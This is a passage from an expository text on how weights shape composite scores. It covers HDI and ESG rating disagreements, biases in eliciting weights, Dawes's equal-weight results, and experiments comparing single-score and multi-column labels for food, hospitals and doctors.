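The size of a lead at equal weights is a poor guide to its robustness. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 on the HDI, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead on all three parts of the index, so its lead was completely robust. Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, and Ireland's lead was only 14 per cent robust.

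Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs kept the same order under every set of weights, and 20 were at least 25 per cent robust. The figure for all 177 countries is much higher, partly because it includes many pairs of countries so far apart that few people would need an index to rank them. People often consult a ranking to compare close competitors, and those comparisons depend most on the weights.

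The HDI is also a favourable case because richer countries tend to have healthier and better-educated people. If its three parts were unrelated, one country would be ahead on all three in only a quarter of pairs. *Composite Indices*, by the same economists, relates the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau in the HDI, the Index of Economic Freedom and the Environmental Performance Index. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With only two objectives and no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that they agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and no choice of weights can reverse the order of those pairs.

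A high share of robust pairs can therefore come from a list with many poor options. Once we delete the dominated diet, none of the three remaining pairs is fully robust, and the same is true of any pair of undominated options.

### Trade-offs behind a stable ranking

Weights can matter even when they don't change the ranking. No weights would put Sweden above Australia in the 2004 data, but a Swedish government that wanted a higher score would still need the weights to know whether better schools or better hospitals would raise it more.

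The economist Martin Ravallion examined these trade-offs after the United Nations revised the HDI in 2010. The old index averaged the three scores, so one point of health always offset one point of income. The new index uses their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so equal weights now apply to percentage changes instead of points.

Suppose a poor country scores 0.60 on health and 0.20 on income. Raising its income score to 0.21 is a 5 per cent improvement, and so is raising its health score to 0.63. In the new index, one point of income is therefore worth three points of health. In a country that scores 0.90 on both, a point of income is worth one point of health. If the poor country's income score rose to 0.21 while its health score fell to 0.58, the old index would fall but the new one would rise.

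In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the revision had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. The revised index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He thought most users would not notice the change in the longevity weight.

Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, argued that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that even calculating them was wrong. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion found this puzzling because Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient for assuming constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if the trade-offs matter.

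Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI from a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* accepts that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but argues that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. People can therefore find a set of weights reasonable and still reject the ranking it produces, so checking only the weights or only the ranking may miss a problem with the other.

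### Why ratings of companies disagree

Disagreements about scores can matter more than disagreements about weights. Many investors use ESG ratings, which judge companies' environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies in 2014 and found an average correlation of 0.54 between two agencies' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation is about 0.99 for credit ratings, which have a much clearer target, the probability of default.

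The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and child labour, and averaged the indicators within each category. They estimated each agency's weights by finding the weights that best reproduced its ratings from its category scores. This let them divide the disagreement between agencies into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Average share |
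|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency covers lobbying and another does not | 38% |
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases | 56% |
| Weight | Both agencies cover lobbying and labour practices, but one gives labour practices more weight | 6% |

To isolate the effect of measurement, they applied the same weights to both agencies' scores in the categories that both covered. The share for weights is what remained after subtracting the shares for scope and measurement. It ranged from −10 to 22 per cent across the 15 pairs of agencies. A negative share means that differences in weights partly cancelled other differences. Under a second statistical method, scope was as important as measurement, but weights still played a minor role.

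Making the agencies use the same weights would therefore do little to make them agree, but the ranking of companies could still depend heavily on the weights. Suppose two analysts both use weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for harm, health risk and effort, but one scores the vegan diet's health risk at 60 and the other at 40. Their totals for the vegan diet are 74 and 70, and the difference comes entirely from the health risk scores. Both analysts put the omnivorous diet first, but both would put the vegan diet first if they switched to weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

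The 6 per cent figure for weights also depends on counting scope, meaning which categories are included, as a separate source of disagreement. Leaving out a category has the same effect on a total as giving it a weight of zero, so scope and weights could both be counted as judgements about what matters. Together they account for 44 per cent of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this argument but keep the two separate because agencies do not collect data on categories they leave out. The distinction is useful in practice because someone who wanted to include animal suffering in the German dietary model would need new data as well as a new weight.

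Poor measurement can also make weights look unimportant. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, perhaps because one analyst often assessed the whole company. This "rater effect" explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores, after allowing for differences between companies and categories. If an analyst's general impression of a company raises or lowers all its scores, almost any weights will produce a similar rating, even though the company's actual record on pollution and labour might be much more mixed.

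### How people set weights

The weights people give can depend on how analysts present the objectives. A weight should change with the range of its scale, so in swing weighting analysts ask people about the improvement from the worst level to the best. In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges in an experiment and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires.

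They measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, but elsewhere he describes the typical adjustment as about half of what it should be.

How the analyst asks for weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) describes two experiments with three methods. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated how much of one thing they would give up for another. But people put more weight on the most important attribute with this last method than with the other two, so analysts using different methods could get different weights from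 the same person.

Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, surveyed earlier research on such effects. According to Monat, they found that in every study people took too little notice of the range, and they advised analysts not to rely on direct judgements of importance.

Monat thinks these errors often leave the final decision unchanged, but he gives an example in which they change it. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10. The table compares the cheapest car, a Cavalier, with the most expensive, an Accord, which is the best of the three on everything except price.

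| Adjustment for the narrow price range | Weight on price | Cavalier | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | **7.0** | 3.0 |
| Partial (index of 0.62) | 0.51 | **5.1** | 4.9 |
| Full | 0.18 | 1.8 | **8.2** |

A higher total is better here. Even with the adjustment found for swing weighting, the buyer would choose a worse car to save $200.

The diet example gives a similar result. Deleting the animal-based diet narrowed the ranges for harm and health risk, so a person using swing weights should have lowered their ratings of both swings. If they lowered each rating by less than about 82 per cent of the required amount, the reduced-meat diet would wrongly move ahead of the omnivorous one.

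Monat recommends global scales, whose ends come from a person's wider experience, so that a small difference in price cannot cover the whole scale. But the weight still has to fit the scale, because a weight that suits a price scale from $14,000 to $18,000 would be too low for one from $10,000 to $30,000.

People may also weight an objective differently when an analyst divides it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

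One explanation is that people start by giving every item on a list the same weight and then adjust too little, as *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes. If a table has three columns for effort, one for harm and one for health risk, effort starts with 60 per cent of the weight. Grouping the three effort columns under one heading lowers that starting weight to a third. Someone who cares little about effort might reduce either figure, but would probably still give effort more weight when its columns are listed separately.

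The evidence about individuals is less clear. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that an average over a large group does not describe how each person behaves, and that averages tend towards even weights. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports a later experiment in which dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. An analyst therefore cannot correct for splitting by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of every divided objective. It would be safer to ask for weights with the objectives grouped in more than one way and see whether the winner changes.

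### When rough weights are good enough

Some evidence suggests that errors in weights may not matter much. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied ways of predicting an outcome from several indicators, such as a student's grades from test scores and earlier marks. He compared people's own predictions with weighted totals of the indicators, using random weights, equal weights or weights fitted to past data. The random weights always had the right sign, so a better test score never counted against a student. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual outcome.

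| Outcome | People's judgement | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | **0.46** |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than people's judgement in every comparison and better than fitted weights in two. Fitted weights are unreliable in small samples, and Dawes thought researchers needed 15 to 20 cases for each indicator before fitting was worthwhile.

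The result depends on several conditions. The analyst has to know which direction of each indicator is better and put the indicators on comparable scales, usually by giving them the same average and spread. The indicators should also not be negatively correlated. To see why, suppose one analyst ranks options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are two indicators with the same spread. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the correlation between the two analysts' totals is

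(4 + 5ρ) ÷ (5 + 4ρ).

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.96 | −0.69 |

The analysts get similar results despite their different weights when the indicators agree, but one analyst's best options tend to be the other's worst when the indicators conflict strongly. The last row uses the correlation between harm and effort across the omnivorous, reduced-meat and vegan diets. Including the animal-based diet weakens that correlation to about −0.60, because this diet scores badly on harm without being especially easy. Deleting dominated options can therefore make the choice of weights matter more.

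Dawes noticed a related effect in university admissions. The indicators tend to be negatively correlated among accepted students, since a student with poor grades probably needed excellent test scores to get in.

Dawes's comparisons also need an outcome to check against, such as students' grades, which equal weights predicted well. A weighted total of harm, health risk and effort does not predict anything that researchers could look up. They could test whether it matches people's choices of diet, but a good match would only show that the weights describe those people, who may be wrong about how much a hen's suffering matters.

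Dawes nevertheless recommended equal weights for some decisions without a measurable outcome. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents argued that these would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, and the city adopted it.

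The new bullet dominated the standard one, so it was an improvement whatever the weights. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight bullets were undominated and that any weights would have picked one of them. Equal weights decided which of the eight the police would use. The experts' ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave about two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single measure. If the policymakers had combined the two and then used equal weights, stopping effectiveness would have counted for half instead of a third, and they might have chosen a different bullet.

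Part of Dawes's conclusion does apply to moral objectives. A small error in the weights can change the winner only when the totals are already close, so the option chosen is only slightly worse than the best one. Suppose the family that weights health risk and effort equally should put 0.65 on harm but uses 0.6. They choose the reduced-meat diet, which totals 36.75 under the correct weights, instead of the vegan diet, which totals 34.5, so their choice is only 2.25 points worse. A person who uses the weights favouring effort when the weights favouring harm are correct chooses the omnivorous diet, at 64, instead of the vegan diet, at 24, which is 40 points worse. Moral disagreements often involve large differences in weights like this one, as in Nord's survey about giving priority to the worst-off.

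Equal weights are also easier to defend within an objective than between objectives. An analyst might combine blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar into a score for the risk of heart disease. These indicators tend to rise together, and researchers can check the score against who later falls ill. But the parts of the harm column can conflict, as they do for beef and chicken, and no later observation would show how much suffering is as bad as a tonne of greenhouse gas.

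## Whether people decide better with one score or several

Defenders of a single score argue that most people can't combine several figures in their heads. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett, in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, concluded from a large body of research that people can use only a few variables at once, although they often ask for more. Critics of exact verdicts, such as Manski and Stirling, worry that a single number makes people too certain. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly with food labels and reports on hospitals and doctors.

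### Reading a food label

Some food labels give one overall grade, and others rate each nutrient separately. *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) compared five labels in an online experiment with 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of the five, assigned at random.

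All five labels helped. With Nutri-Score, a coloured grade from A to E, the number of correct rankings rose by 229 per cent for cakes and 47 per cent for pizzas. The table compares each label with Reference Intakes, which lists amounts and percentages for each nutrient. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of a larger improvement were three times as high as with Reference Intakes. The last column covers only the 62 per cent of participants who remembered seeing their label.

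| Label | What it shows | Odds ratio, all participants | Odds ratio, those who remembered the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One overall grade, in colour | 3.07 | 3.64 |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | Red, amber or green for each nutrient | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Health Star Rating | One overall rating, in a single colour | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each nutrient above a limit | 1.28 | 2.00 |

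Nutri-Score came first in all 12 countries. *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers*, with 12,391 participants, found similar odds ratios, 3.23 for Nutri-Score and 1.68 for the traffic lights. Two of Egnell's co-authors, Serge Hercberg and Chantal Julia, had helped develop Nutri-Score.

Having one score can't be the whole explanation, because the Health Star Rating also gives one score and did worse than the traffic lights. Nutri-Score and the traffic lights were the only colour-coded labels, and Egnell and colleagues think that colour helps people notice and interpret a label. Among people who remembered their label, the stars did nearly as well as the traffic lights. The comparison between the coloured labels favours a single score, although the two also differ in layout.

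People do not necessarily prefer the label that helps them most. In *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019), participants gave the traffic lights the most favourable ratings on qualities such as liking and trust.

### Buying food

Understanding a label does not necessarily change what people buy. *Consumers' food choices, understanding and perceptions* reports a Belgian experiment in which Nutri-Score was the best label for helping people rank foods, but the foods they chose did not differ significantly between labels.

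Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, did find a difference. They gave each of 5,636 American adults a $35 budget in a simulated online supermarket with about 5,300 products. A comparison group saw stars on the healthier products only, as shoppers in many American stores do. A second group saw an overall rating on every product, from poor to best. A third saw whether each product was low, medium or high in saturated fat, sodium and added sugar, a design close to the one the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in January 2025.

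The overall rating made people's baskets 2.42 points healthier on a 100-point scale, while the three separate ratings made no difference. Grummon and colleagues suggest that people struggled to combine ratings that might conflict. The benefit did not depend on income, education or skill at reading nutrition information. Participants did not spend their own money, but they believed one in 50 of them would receive the groceries.

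Food labels have much smaller effects in real shops than in laboratory studies. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, tested four labels in 40 French supermarkets, ten per label, and used another 20 for comparison. The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

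Among single-score labels, Nutri-Score raised purchases of the healthiest third of labelled foods by 14 per cent, while SENS had essentially no benefit. Among labels that show nutrients separately, the traffic-light label Nutri-Couleurs raised these purchases by 8 per cent, while Nutri-Repère, which showed each nutrient as a blue bar, had essentially no benefit. Design may explain some of the variation within each type. A packet with SENS showed only the product's own symbol, whereas Nutri-Score showed all five grades with the product's own enlarged, so a shopper could see where the food stood on the scale.

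Even Nutri-Score did not reduce purchases of the least healthy foods, and its small effect on the whole basket could have been due to chance. *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System* (2022) found only two other randomised trials of Nutri-Score with actual purchases. In one, with 484 customers of a university cafeteria, those who saw the grades were 10 per cent more likely to buy a healthier item, but they bought no fewer unhealthy ones and ended up with more calories. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a July 2026 review, also concludes that Nutri-Score often helps people rank foods but improves their purchases only modestly.

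Readers may also let one score affect how they judge another. *The impact of an eco-score label on US consumers' perceptions* describes a German experiment with one label for health and another for environmental impact. People thought French fries were healthier when they saw both labels than when they saw only the health label. Similarly, someone who sees in the diet table that the vegan diet does little harm might underestimate its health risk.

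### Choosing a hospital or a doctor

In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) asked 303 working-age adults to choose between hospitals and answer questions about the information they saw. In the first of three studies, people who saw less information understood the important facts about cost and quality better, and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, more people chose a higher-quality hospital when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate. In the third, people did better when higher numbers meant better performance. Peters and colleagues found especially strong benefits among people with weaker number skills.

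These results support simplifying a table at least as much as they support adding up its scores. An analyst could apply the third result to the diet table by scoring benefits instead of drawbacks, so that the best diet on each objective had the highest number. The ideal number of columns is also unknown. A Dutch experiment, *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, looked for the best number of quality measures to show and did not find one. Readers' skills seemed to matter more than the number of measures.

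Simplification can also hide useful differences. In *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients’ decision making*, an experiment in Yunnan, China, people who saw numbers were better than people who saw star ratings at spotting low-performing doctors, but no better at spotting high-performing ones.

Cerully, Parker and colleagues tested summary scores more directly in *Improving Patients' Choice of Clinician by Including Roll-up Measures* (2019). They asked 550 Americans to choose a doctor on a mock website. One group saw summary scores, another saw the detailed scores behind them, and a third saw both.

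| Result | Summary scores | Detailed scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a doctor whom another outperformed | 23.4% | 36.3% | 25.6% |
| Chose against their own stated preferences | 45.6% | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| Average number of actions on the website | 10.5 | 14.9 | 19.2 |

People who saw only the detailed scores did more on the website than people who saw only summaries, but they chose worse. This is better evidence for summary scores than most of the food trials, because choosing an outperformed doctor is a mistake much like choosing a dominated diet, and the result in the second row is based on the participants' own preferences. But the advantage in that row is small.

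Showing summary and detailed scores together worked almost as well as showing summaries alone, so an analyst can get most of the benefit without hiding the details. In *Let Consumers Drill Down to Components of Roll-Up Scores*, the US health research agency AHRQ recommends showing readers a summary first and letting them open the figures behind it.

Splitting an objective into parts can also affect which health plan people choose. In an interview in Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*, a researcher described an experiment in which people were 14 per cent more likely to choose a "high-value" plan when they saw a summary of its costs instead of five separate cost figures. The researcher thought that seeing five cost figures leads people to think cost is more important.

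### Exact figures and stated uncertainty

The critics' worry about false precision has some support. In *The power of precise numbers* (2013), Zhang and Schwarz told people that a DVD player cost either $29.75 or $30. They told some people that the price came from the retailer, and others that a computer program had averaged the prices at several shops. The exact price influenced people's later estimates more than the round one did, but only when it came from the retailer, apparently because people assume that someone who mentions the cents has a reason to.

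Exact figures can also make people trust their source more. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues found that people took a number like 3,012, rather than 3,000, as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that, in the same research, people judged someone who quoted a return of 6.4 per cent, rather than 6 per cent, to be more reliable and were more likely to ask that person for advice.

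An analyst who gives the reduced-meat diet a total of 38.3 might therefore seem more competent than one who says "about 40", even though both use the same invented scores. Exact scores in separate columns could have the same effect.

Analysts could add a range, but they may fear that readers will then trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. The experiments used short news texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, and expressed uncertainty as a numerical range or in words. A range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not significantly reduce trust in its source. Expressing the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number more. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted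 the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people. Older studies had more mixed results. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

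A small loss of trust in the number is no reason to hide a range, since people ought to rely less on a figure once they know it is uncertain. But these experiments tested uncertainty about facts, and readers might respond differently to a range that comes from disagreement about values, like the vegan diet's 24 to 74.

### Who decides which choice is correct

In most of these experiments, the designers decided which choices were correct. Egnell and colleagues define understanding as the ability to interpret a label "as intended by its designers". Dubois and colleagues judged purchases with a British scoring system that gives a food up to 10 points each for energy, sugar, saturated fat and sodium, and subtracts up to 5 points each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. Nutri-Score is adapted from this weighted total, so shoppers who follow Nutri-Score will tend to do well on this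 measure, whether or not its weights suit them. A person with high blood pressure might sensibly care most about salt and get more help from a separate salt rating.

Grummon and colleagues considered a similar problem, since their main scale measured nutrients by the weight of the food, as the overall rating did, whereas the nutrient labels used amounts per serving. The overall rating still did best on the whole when they switched to amounts per serving. The choice of standard did affect the result for one other type of label, which warned of high saturated fat, sodium or added sugar. These warnings did not make baskets healthier on the main scale, but people who saw them bought 0.39 fewer items high in any of the three, close to the reduction of 0.43 with the overall rating.

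Researchers can at least test a nutrition score against later illness, but they can't test a moral weight that way, so an experiment that marked one diet as correct could give a misleading result. Suppose 100 people see only the equal-weight totals for the diets, and all choose the reduced-meat diet, which scores best. By their own weights, 40 should have chosen the vegan diet, 35 the reduced-meat diet and 25 the omnivorous diet. Another 100 people with the same mix of values see only the separate scores. In each group of like-minded people, 70 per cent choose the diet that fits their weights, and the rest split evenly between the other two.

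| Standard | Total only | Separate scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the diet with the best published total | 100% | 34% |
| Chose the diet that fits their own weights | 35% | 70% |

The total looks far better by the first standard and far worse by the second. If 80 of the 100 people had weights that favoured the reduced-meat diet, the total would do better by both standards. A single score therefore helps readers choose well by their own standards when more of them agree with its verdict than could find their own best option from the columns.

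Such agreement is not guaranteed even in health care. *The elicitation of patient and physician preferences for calculating consumer-based composite measures* (2023) describes choice experiments in which patients and referring physicians gave considerably different weights to measures of hospital quality.

Without assuming which weights are right, researchers can still test whether readers understand the scores, avoid dominated options and trust the source. They can also compare choices with the readers' own stated weights, as Cerully and colleagues did. But a choice that doesn't match those weights is not always a mistake, because people make errors in setting weights and may change them for good reasons. *How do consumers respond when presented with novel doctor performance information?* used data from the same project and found that people cared more about safety and technical quality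 after seeing how doctors performed.

### A test for moral choices

A more direct test would use a choice with moral stakes and vary the published weights as well as the presentation. A test about diets could work as follows.

1. Participants state their weights on harm, health risk and effort by swing weighting, about a week before they choose. *How exposure to patient narratives affects stereotyped choices of primary care clinicians* used a similar delay so that people would not choose a doctor merely to match their earlier answers, and 85 per cent of participants returned.
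2. The researchers randomly assign each person to see the separate scores, a total, both, or the separate scores with sliders that calculate a total from the person's own weights.
3. Where the researchers supply the total, half of the participants see one that favours harm and half see one that favours effort.
4. Each person orders two weeks of meals, which they actually receive.
5. Everyone then sees all the versions, reads the main arguments for different weights and has a chance to change a second order.

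The researchers would keep the dominated animal-based diet on the list to help show whether people had understood the table. Apart from that check, they would not mark any diet as correct, because someone who gave a hen's suffering no weight could still choose consistently.

The third step would show how far a published total replaces readers' own judgement. Random assignment should make the two halves' values similar on average. If many more people ordered vegan meals when the total gave more weight to harm, the analyst's weights would be changing their choices. If the orders hardly differed, this worry about totals would be exaggerated, at least for diets.

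The sliders would help separate difficulty with arithmetic from uncertainty about values. People who know their weights but can't combine the scores should choose more consistently with sliders than with columns alone. People who are unsure of their weights might move the sliders back and forth and remain undecided. Researchers could also use the second order to see which presentation led to choices that people kept after further thought, a measure that doesn't rely on the weights people stated at the start.
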